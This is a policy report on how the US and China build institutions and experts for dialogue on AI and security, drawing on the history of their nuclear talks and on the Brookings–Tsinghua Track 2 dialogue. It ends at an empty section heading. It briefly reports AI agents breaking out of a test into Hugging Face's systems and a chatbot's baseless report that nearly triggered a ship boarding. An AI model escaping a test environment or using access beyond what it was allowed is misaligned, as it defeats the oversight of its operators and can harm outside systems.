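# US and Chinese capacity for dialogue on AI and security: institutions, experts and how to build them

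## What each side needs for a security dialogue on AI

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and each regards the other as its main military competitor. Experts from the two countries have met since 2019 to discuss the resulting dangers, and their governments first did so in 2024. In September 2026 the governments agreed to set up a new official dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. When Trump met President Xi Jinping again, in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety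 risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange is harder than agreeing to talk, because each side needs someone who knows how the tests work and someone with the authority to decide which results may leave the country.

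### What the talks are about

AI enters the security relationship through ordinary military work, through the systems around nuclear weapons, and through the most capable commercial models.

Military uses of AI can be mundane. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship sailing in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. CNN published the story on September 18, citing four sources, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a spokesperson for China's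 Foreign Ministry said they did not know of the episode.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe how the risks grow with the level of command. At the tactical level, AI speeds up intelligence work and steers unmanned vehicles, and the consequences mostly stay local. At the theater level, algorithms combine intelligence from many sources and advise commanders, and events can move faster than the commanders can follow. At the strategic level, AI affects nuclear deterrence. The cargo ship incident shows that a low-level error can have more than local consequences, since an error that began with one analyst and one ship nearly put American special forces on the deck of a Chinese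 vessel.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Both governments have said that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. But Xiao and colleagues point out that AI is spreading through long chains of people and machines, so it can shape what a leader knows and which options a leader considers without making the decision. They think a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and want the two countries to work out which uses are unacceptable. This is harder to discuss than who decides on nuclear use, because it requires people who know what the software does at each step.

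Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise another kind of problem because private companies build them and people with no tie to either government can misuse them. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* proposed that officials discuss AI systems that could help someone attack hospitals, dams or electrical grids, or develop and release dangerous pathogens. Models can also do damage that nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS treats the incident as a reason for sustained communication between the two countries.

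The common danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network on its own, Beijing would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether Washington had sent it. Diplomats try to prevent such mistakes with confidence-building measures, which are limited steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side. Examples include notifications, shared definitions and the incident channel.

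### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state to anything, so officials have to be careful in them, because an idea that a delegate floats can look like a national position. Officials are also short of time. In *From Geneva*, a podcast conversation (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who now takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, recalled that people in government cannot spend a hundred hours in dialogue on each problem or write fifty-page studies of it.

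Track 2 (many writers use "Track II") means unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and other experts. These participants have the time for dialogue, and they can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Both governments keep what Edelman called "total deniability" and can take up an idea or walk away from it. According to Brookings, the American and Chinese teams in the longest-running Track 2 dialogue on AI worked discreetly partly because they hoped their governments would gain the confidence to take up the same questions officially. However, agreements reached in Track 2 aren't binding, and Edelman conceded that Track 2 can never claim more access than Track 1.

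Track 1.5 lies between the two. Officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts, so they hear the arguments firsthand and can take them back to their ministries. On August 25, 2026, for example, Beijing hosted the third round of a China–US Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), representatives of Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the New York-based nonprofit Asia Society, and the agenda included AI, trade and political trust. Officials attending privately still cannot make commitments, and their presence may make everyone else more guarded.

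### Strategic stability

"Strategic stability", a central term in talks on nuclear weapons, has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it means that neither side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race to build more of them.

One way AI could disturb strategic stability is by improving detection. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so its deterrent depends on being able to retaliate with those that survive an American strike. For a long time China protected its arsenal by keeping its size secret. As American detection improved, that secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed missiles that move on land and under the sea, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. The United States is now trying to develop ways to monitor the land-based launchers from space.

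Suppose that AI could pick most of those launchers out of satellite data in minutes. American planners might then think that a first strike could succeed. Chinese planners would face what Xiao and colleagues describe as a "use it or lose it" dilemma. A country that doubts its weapons will survive has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and to build more in peacetime. The tracking would not have to work well to have these effects, as long as Chinese planners believed that it might. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions would not prevent this, because none of it requires putting AI into NC3.

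Many Chinese international relations scholars and foreign-policy practitioners use the phrase more broadly, to mean overall stability between nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among several. Brookings contrasts them with a smaller group of Chinese technical and military experts who keep to the narrow sense and often take part in nuclear dialogues. Both governments have recently begun using the broad sense in official language. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a document largely about trade, announced that the two presidents had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In November they agreed to draw up an action plan for it. An arms-control specialist who reads those words in the narrow sense would take them for a nuclear commitment that neither president made. Unless the context shows otherwise,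 the narrow sense is the useful one for discussing AI and weapons.

### Capacity in four questions

One of the CISS essays suggests a deliberately narrow job for a crisis line between the two countries, which is to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Diplomats cannot do this alone, because each side also needs technicians to examine the affected systems, someone to judge how far to trust their findings, and someone authorized to describe those findings to a rival government while the incident is still under way.

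Capacity here means the people, institutions, authority and continuity a country needs to prepare a dialogue, conduct it and act on its results. Four questions help assess how much capacity a country has.

- Who are the trained people? The work calls for knowledge of how AI models behave and fail, of how armed forces would use them, and of how the other country's government makes decisions. One person rarely has all of it. Even vocabulary takes effort: the American and Chinese teams in the Track 2 dialogue found that they needed a glossary to be sure what the other side meant by terms such as "autonomy".
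- Which institutions employ them? Expertise that sits in a university is of little use in an emergency unless an official knows whom to call. China's Foreign Ministry relies heavily on outside experts and think tanks for its knowledge of AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.
- Can they reach or bind decision-makers? Getting a hearing is one thing and committing a government is another. Some Chinese scholars conclude from the nuclear talks that the American experts who attend often favor strategic stability but cannot stop their own leaders from abandoning it when they plan new weapons, Brookings reports.
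- Do they outlast a change of government or funder? The official AI channel of 2024 did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Unofficial talks depend on donors instead; the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the first years of the Track 2 dialogue on AI. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that US–China dialogues last when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something of value.

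A country can do well on one question and badly on another. In the most common mismatch, which Asia Society calls the expertise–authority gap, the people who can evaluate AI systems are not the people with the power to decide. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In China, the Foreign Ministry speaks for the country in international AI talks, but it has neither the technical staff to assess a model nor the rank to direct the ministries and security agencies that matter most.

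Dialogue also requires counterparts, meaning bodies or officials on each side whose function and rank match. CAISI is a government agency that tests models. The nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of institutions, and although several of its members test models, the network itself does not. An American official who wants to compare test results therefore has no single Chinese office to contact. The problem also occurs at higher levels. Shortly before the summit of May 2026, Washington was still waiting for Beijing to designate a counterpart for the planned AI talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*.

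Asia Society grants that mistrust and rivalry are fundamental, but argues that weak bureaucratic capacity may be the more immediate constraint, because a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agencies follow it up. The incident channel gives this argument some support. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that two months after Trump and Xi agreed on the channel, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

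Yet a shortage of staff can result from a lack of political will. A government that badly wants a result can hire people and give them a mandate. ChinaTechNews reported that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, as saying that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or controls on chip exports, and that both leaders might prefer to start with something easy. Lack of capacity and lack of will can be told apart only in some cases. Capacity is the more likely explanation if both leaders wanted talks and the talks still achieved little. If trained people were ready and a government canceled the meeting or refused the visas, the cause was a lack of will.

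### Chronology

The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, and CISS began their Track 2 dialogue on AI in October 2019 and had held fourteen rounds by June 2026. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September 2026 the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Within a week, the governments announced the new dialogue and the incident channel, with the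 next exchange due in November.

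## The US–China nuclear dialogues and the experts they trained

The closest precedent for a US–China dialogue on AI and security is the one on nuclear weapons. By the early 1980s, China had had nuclear weapons for nearly two decades but employed few people who studied arms control, meaning agreed limits on building, testing and using weapons. Over the next thirty years it trained a community of specialists, partly with American help. They learned to discuss nuclear strategy with Americans in detail and with some trust, but no lasting official dialogue followed.

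### Weapons scientists take up arms control

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's bomb project, responded with a report titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He saw the treaty mainly as an attempt to keep China from getting the bomb, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019), a history of contacts between US and Chinese scientists.

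Two developments in the 1980s made arms control harder to dismiss. The first was President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defenses against nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders feared that it would start an arms race, distract China from economic growth and leave its small arsenal less able to deter an attack. Hsu (1999), in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, traces the start of arms control studies in many Chinese organizations to this fear. The second came in 1986, when Deng Xiaoping overruled the managers of the weapons program and ended nuclear testing in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues realized that diplomacy could suddenly change their work. They thought Washington would push next for a ban on all tests, and they wanted to know what to expect.

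The weapons laboratories became the center of the new field. In April 1988 the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM), part of China's weapons design complex, helped host a course on disarmament in Beijing. Its partners were an Italian-run school and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that serves the Ministry of State Security. Eight Western scholars and about fifty Chinese took part, according to the Italian school's report (ISODARCO 1988). The course became a seminar held every other year. IAPCM started a research program on science and national security in 1989, and in January 1997 it created an arms control physics division with a research staff of eight.

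Other employers followed more slowly. China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980, but its Foreign Ministry had no arms control department until 1997. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) had two think tanks that did some work on arms control, and Fudan University and Peking University began to offer programs in it. Hsu found that most of these places had few full-time specialists and that real expertise on nuclear arms stayed inside the nuclear complex. Even there, organizations had trouble working together. For example, military experts who wanted to study a treaty to end the production of bomb material had little access to the state corporation that ran the production plants.

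### American teachers and Chinese permission

Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, did more than any other American to open the scientists' channel. He chaired the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists during the 1980s. He was also the Chinese government's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing, which earned him much goodwill and gave him a reason to visit. In May 1988 he came to check on the collider and asked to meet scientists to discuss arms control. About thirty people attended the meeting, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Several of the leading participants had studied in the United States in the 1940s.

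The Chinese scientists first asked Panofsky where his committee's budget came from. He answered that it came from private foundations and the committee's own accumulated funds. According to Wang, one of the Chinese scientists pointed out that China had no such organization, and another doubted that scientists who took government money for the talks could call themselves independent.

Zhu had to obtain clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, before the first formal meeting in October 1988. He did not attend the sessions, but the Chinese team reported to him every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. In 1991 he became chairman of a permanent partner group, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control. The defense commission that oversaw the weapons laboratories sponsored the group at first, and a nominally nongovernmental peace association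 later took over. All the group's members were government employees, and Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations.

This made the Chinese group less independent than Panofsky's committee but gave it more direct access to people in power. Panofsky freely criticized American nuclear doctrine but had no responsibility for American weapons, while Zhu was still helping to run China's weapons program. In the early years, therefore, the gap between expertise and authority was narrower on the Chinese side.

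Training accompanied the talks. From the late 1980s, the China Institute of Atomic Energy sent scientists to Los Alamos National Laboratory to learn to measure and account for nuclear material. Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant on arms control, worked with Panofsky at Stanford. In 1994 two of China's leading arms control figures, Hu Side and Qian Shaojun, toured the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Hu was a weapons designer who had founded the Beijing seminar, and Qian was a general who had commanded China's nuclear test site. Their visit led to a laboratory exchange program sponsored by the US Department of Energy. The program held five major workshops in its first two years, and in June 1998 the laboratories gave officials in Beijing a demonstration of a system for safeguarding nuclear material.

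That exchange collapsed in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying from a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox. Chinese scientists already had a grievance from the early 1990s, when, according to a Chinese technical expert's essay for Brookings, China showed American scientists its weapons laboratory and test site and the United States then went back on its offer of a return visit to its test site in Nevada. Later attempts to revive the exchange failed because Washington would not acknowledge that the exchange had benefited both countries. Chinese organizers have worried ever since that an American government might again block the American half of a reciprocal arrangement.

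The new specialists at IAPCM soon gave technical support to China's delegation in the negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. They did not make the decision to sign, and Gill and Medeiros show in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China signed despite deep reservations among its military scientists. China was under strong outside pressure. After France's last test in January 1996, it was the only country still testing, Japan had suspended part of its aid in protest, and most of the developing world wanted the ban. Wang thinks that the talks with American scientists may also have helped persuade Beijing, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and nobody can tell without fuller access to Chinese archives. The specialists enabled China to negotiate competently once its leaders had decided to take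 part.

### Twenty-two meetings in Beijing and Hawaii

The largest of the nuclear dialogues began in 2004. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld wanted the two militaries to "demystify" each other, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed to pay for regular meetings of experts and officials. It spent about $5 million over fifteen years, or a little under $230,000 a meeting, according to Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by American and Chinese participants. Half of the 22 meetings took place in Beijing, where the Americans could reach interested officials directly, and half in Hawaii, which was less formal and left both delegations equally jet-lagged. Of the several American organizers, the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, led for much of that time, and the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, convened the Hawaii meetings.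 The main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, a think tank with ties to the PLA.

The Beijing series started with 29 participants and grew to more than 80 after 2009. The Chinese delegation came to include serving and retired officers, ambassadors, weapons scientists and scholars. China's nuclear missile force, then called the Second Artillery, at first sent observers who sat in the back row. Later, its officers gave presentations. The American delegation included serving officials from the Defense, State and Energy departments and retired four-star commanders. All of them attended in a private capacity.

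| Dialogue | Years | American host and source of money | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' exchange | From 1988 | National Academy of Sciences; private foundations | Physicists, weapons designers, defense analysts |
| Laboratory exchange | 1995–1998 | National laboratories; Department of Energy | Staff of nuclear laboratories |
| Monterey conference | 1998–2016 | Middlebury Institute; State Department | Diplomats and outside experts |
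| Beijing and Hawaii dialogues | 2004–2019 | Pacific Forum, Naval Postgraduate School and others; Defense Department | Officials in a private capacity, officers, scientists, scholars |

At first the two sides mostly talked past each other. Santoro (2022) recalls in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that early rounds drifted to current news while the Chinese experts recited prepared positions. Vocabulary was part of the problem. Chinese experts avoided the word "deterrence" because to them it suggested blackmail, so they would not agree that China was modernizing its weapons to "strengthen deterrence". The participants went back and defined their basic terms. In the separate scientists' exchange, the two academies' groups did the same and published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008.

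The dialogue took several years to move from definitions to real discussion. In 2008 the Americans watched their Chinese colleagues argue among themselves about whether China should keep its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Hu Side gave a detailed briefing on the modernization of China's arsenal, and the Americans explained how they and the Russians checked each other's compliance with treaties. The sponsor also paid for analysis between meetings, so that participants could use new work when they returned to a question at the next session. Roberts, who took part in most of the meetings, thinks this analysis drove much of the progress in the middle years and that the dialogue lost momentum partly because the analysis stopped.

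The dialogues' only written products were short public summaries, reports to the sponsor and, as a spinoff, a 2012 joint study by American and Chinese experts. The more important product was a group of people who had met twice a year for over a decade and knew how the other side reasoned.

### What the participants thought they had achieved

On September 21 and 22, 2020, about a dozen experts from each country met online to review the dialogues. The hosts were the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a think tank with ties to the Foreign Ministry. Two Chinese and two American participants wrote papers for the meeting.

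Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, called the dialogues successful. She wrote that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, although they still doubted that it would hold in an extreme crisis. The Chinese learned that a country without such a policy does not necessarily plan to strike first.

Roberts, a former Pentagon official for nuclear policy, also judged the process a success. It helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly and let Washington try out ideas informally. But the two sides never agreed on what the main risks were or how to reduce them. Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador, was more critical. He thought the participants kept returning to the same complaints and failed to carry points of agreement from one meeting to the next. For example, American and Chinese experts gave parallel briefings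 on how missile defense affected China's deterrent but never followed up with a joint analysis.

Li Bin, a Tsinghua University professor who once worked at IAPCM, complained that while missile defense came up often in the talks, space, cyber and AI received little or no attention. Yao, however, lists all three among the topics discussed. Both could be right if the subjects were on the agenda but weren't discussed in depth. One reason may be that, according to Roberts, the organizers struggled to find participants for sessions on space and cyber conflict because few Americans had studied those subjects in relation to China.

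Roberts saw a wider imbalance between the two countries' pools of experts. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, China's experts could explain their own policy well but knew little about the bilateral military relationship or the concepts Americans used to discuss it. Since then they had become more numerous and sophisticated, and many young people and new institutions had joined the field. The United States had replaced experts who retired but not added to their number, and about as many institutions worked on the subject as twenty years before. American thinking about China often seemed underdeveloped to him, because Russia dominated nuclear policy and North Korea dominated missile defense policy. Roberts gives no headcounts, and he directed a center that would benefit from more investment in the field. But he had to find American participants himself, and his account contradicts the common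 assumption that China is the side short of expertise.

### One phrase, two agendas

The two meanings of "strategic stability" correspond to two schools of thought in China, and the difference affected what the delegations wanted to discuss. The holistic school, which the Brookings essay associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses the broad sense. Its members think a nuclear dialogue also needs sessions on the general political situation. Members of the narrow school, such as Lu Yin, a PLA senior colonel, use the term as most American specialists do.

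The disagreement also affects when to talk. An arms sale to Taiwan damages stability in the broad sense, so suspending nuclear talks in response is consistent with that view. But anyone who holds the narrow view would want the talks most when relations are worst. The two sides also disagreed about how trust develops. American participants thought cooperation between working-level officials could gradually build confidence higher up. Their Chinese colleagues replied that confidence has to start with the leaders, and cited the fate of the laboratory exchange as proof.

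US policy was inconsistent too. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration had strategic stability removed from the agenda of the Monterey conference. A decade later the Obama administration invited China to an official dialogue on strategic stability, and some Chinese experts complained that it never defined the term precisely.

Agreement on the narrow definition still leaves room for dispute. In March 2024, Chinese and American experts met in Shanghai for their first in-person round since the pandemic. Liu Chong, an arms control specialist at CICIR, thought afterwards that earlier points of agreement were weakening. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* focuses on "mutual vulnerability", the condition in which each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. In earlier rounds, American scholars had argued that the United States could live with being vulnerable to China,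 though it would not say so publicly. But in Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could accept retaliation with a few Chinese warheads, while dozens or hundreds would be an "existential threat".

Liu thinks this makes no sense if Washington has no plans to attack. Liu argues that a larger Chinese arsenal would make an American first strike less tempting without making a Chinese one more likely, so both countries should be safer. An American who objects must therefore want to keep the option of striking first, or of threatening to. But Liu considers only first strikes and does not address another concern. According to Roberts, some American policymakers worried that Chinese leaders who felt safe from nuclear attack might act more aggressively with conventional forces.

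Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, and Liu agree that understanding improved for years and then declined, but they blame different things. Santoro stresses that the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants fell sharply from 2018, after which much of the funding dried up, and that China was expanding its arsenal in the meantime. Liu faults the United States for declaring an era of great-power competition and canceling official dialogues. China also suspended arms control talks in July 2024, two months before Liu's article appeared, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

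They also want different things from future talks. Santoro thinks that reviving unofficial dialogue would be almost pointless unless both sides treat official talks as the goal. Liu wants scholars to build a shared analytical framework first, as the Americans and Soviets did before they signed their arms control treaties. Santoro's lesson from Russia is that close ties between American and Russian experts did nothing to prevent or limit the collapse of relations between their governments. The two lessons are compatible, because a shared framework helps leaders reach an agreement only if they already want one.

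### Why official talks did not follow

Three American administrations sought a nuclear dialogue with China. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to pursue one at a high level, but China was then reluctant to hold it. George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed on a dialogue in 2006, which led to a single meeting of defense experts at the Pentagon in April 2008. An arms sale to Taiwan later that year prevented the follow-up. By 2013 the Obama administration had waited two years for an answer to its invitation.

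Roberts reports that during these years the Chinese experts advised their leaders, apparently unanimously, to accept Obama's invitation, and that the Communist Party rejected the advice. His evidence is what Chinese participants told the Americans, and he adds that some of them mainly wanted another platform for criticizing American weapons programs. Even so, it is hard to explain the refusal by a lack of capacity. China's leaders did not want the talks, although the country had trained experts, institutions that employed them and a standing invitation.

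Chinese experts told the Americans that a country with a small arsenal needs secrecy to protect it, and that the United States uses arms control to constrain its rivals. Chinese participants also suspected that Washington hoped to draw China into an arms race it would lose, as they believed had happened to the Soviet Union.

American experts did not have much more influence at home. China's delegation asked for years whether the United States accepted mutual vulnerability, and the US government never answered. Roberts concluded that American policy had not adapted to what the meetings revealed. For example, the US government kept repeating its assurance that American missile defenses were not aimed at China, even after Chinese experts had explained why they did not believe it. They said China would have only a few missiles left after an American first strike, and even a limited defense might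 stop those.

The unofficial dialogue broke down as well. In September 2018 the United States sanctioned the PLA's Equipment Development Department for buying Russian weapons, and China responded by postponing that year's Beijing meeting. The department and its subordinate units supplied much of the knowledge and many of the people for nuclear dialogues. American visas also became harder to get, and several Chinese participants had been harassed at American airports, according to Yao.

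In 2019 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the single government sponsor on which both series depended, decided to stop funding them, and it formally ended them early the next year. It did so partly because the Chinese participants were becoming less senior and the meetings were producing fewer new insights. The agency also wanted to follow through on American warnings that Track 1.5 could not be a permanent substitute for official talks. The Chinese participants thought this was a mistake, because both countries had lost a useful unofficial dialogue over an unrealistic hope for official talks. The pressure had not produced an official nuclear dialogue by the end of 2022, when Santoro was writing, and the unofficial one had shrunk to a few online meetings.

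### What became of the experts' proposals

A later project on cyberattacks shows how hard it was for unofficial work to affect policy. In 2021 the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organization, published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A country that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may not know who the intruder is, or whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its weapons. In a crisis, it might assume the worst. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that the points raised in this Track 2 work were not reflected in what the two governments agreed.

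A second group had raised the problem at about the same time. The United States Institute of Peace brought together six American and six Chinese experts, including Jiang, for workshops in the winter of 2020. *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim 2021) collects their essays. Many of the contributors wanted rules that would put core NC3 systems off limits to cyber intrusion. Years later Jiang was still proposing a similar rule, under which each country would promise not to attack the AI systems in the other's NC3.

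Many of the twelve also recommended that the two governments jointly affirm that a nuclear war should never be fought. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France did so, on China's initiative according to Liu. The experts may not have persuaded anyone, since Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985. The declaration did not require either military to change its plans, whereas the recommended ban on cyber intrusions would take an option away from both. Jiang points out that the United States has long worked on ways to disable enemy missiles before launch, including by cyberattack.

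The ban would also be difficult to write. Parts of an NC3 network may be widely scattered and also serve civilian or conventional military purposes, so the drafters would have to work out which systems the ban covers. Scholars can describe that problem, but only the militaries have the information needed to solve it. The lack of will and the lack of capacity reinforce each other, because governments that do not want the ban will not assign the people who could draft it.

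### What continues

Some of the older channels have survived. The scientists' exchange that Panofsky started was still running in 2020. IAPCM has also continued to organize conferences, including one in Hangzhou with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*.

From July 7 to 11, 2025, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard University's Project on Managing the Atom and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a Track 2 dialogue on strategic stability. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that the American delegation then held meetings in Beijing, spoke with US Embassy staff and, after returning home, briefed two State Department offices that handle strategic stability and China policy.

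Those briefings gave officials useful information. Asked about China's buildup, Chinese participants said that people in China now consider the existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence, which means keeping just enough weapons to discourage an attack. They also worried that the space-based interceptors in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, might be able to destroy satellites. The Americans conceded that the system could be destabilizing but thought it unlikely to work before the end of Trump's term. Participants did not expect an arms control treaty soon and suggested smaller steps, such as notifying each other of missile launches, managing incidents at sea and in space, and discussing the responsible use of new technologies that affect strategic stability.

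## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

In 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS started what is now the longest-running Track 2 dialogue on AI. It uses some of the same methods as the nuclear talks and involves a few of the same people. Liu Chong, the arms control specialist who wrote about the 2024 nuclear talks in Shanghai, is also on the Chinese team in the AI dialogue.

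### From a conference session to fourteen rounds

In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, an international security conference that included a special session on AI. Afterwards, Brookings representatives asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, gave this account on a public panel in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name Fu and John Allen, a retired American commander who was then president of Brookings, as the founders.

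Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled that an AI system had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The two countries had little contact on the subject. Meserole believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and then reached other countries, and he hoped an understanding between the two leading AI powers would spread in the same way.

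The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, paid for the dialogue's early years. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy who leads the American delegation, said in January 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. Forrest also gave closing remarks at the Munich round in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025).

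The teams have met about twice a year, in third countries or by video during the pandemic. They had completed nine rounds by February 2024, eleven by January 2025 and fourteen by June 2026.

### How a round works

The tenth round took place in Bali on June 16 and 17, 2024, with more than thirty participants. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the program. In the first session, the experts explained 23 terms to one another. Later sessions covered AI companies in the two countries, the official talks that had begun in Geneva the month before, and plans for the dialogue. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ran a crisis simulation. Participants worked in groups to identify the risks of military AI use and looked for ways to keep the crisis from escalating.

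Scenarios became important partly because the experts had few real cases of military AI to discuss. According to Xiao and Zhu, the scenarios have included autonomous weapons, AI in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider said she wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused an accident. When the teams met in person, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same side. The two delegations also took turns writing scenarios, and each could see from the other's choices what the other feared most.

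Before the early rounds, the two sides also exchanged written memos. Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and may feel pressure to do the same. The memos weakened the case for rushing by showing each side that the other's experts knew the dangers, though they could not show that the other's armed forces did too.

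The teams published nothing about the dialogue for several years, which let participants speak more freely. Meserole also credited the dinners and side conversations at the first meetings, through which participants had got to know one another before the pandemic moved the talks online.

Early rounds dealt mostly with how weapons identify targets, whether they comply with international law, and what data developers train them on. More recent rounds have spent more time on frontier models. In Venice in October 2024, the experts discussed catastrophic risks and disinformation (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In Dubai in November 2025, they worked on sorting AI risks into tiers and on the links between AI and nuclear weapons (Tsinghua CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In Munich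 in February 2026, the agenda included misuse by non-state actors, biological security and ways to keep AI systems from escaping human control (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI*, 2026). These newer subjects require more technical knowledge than a discussion of the laws of war.

### A joint paper on military crises

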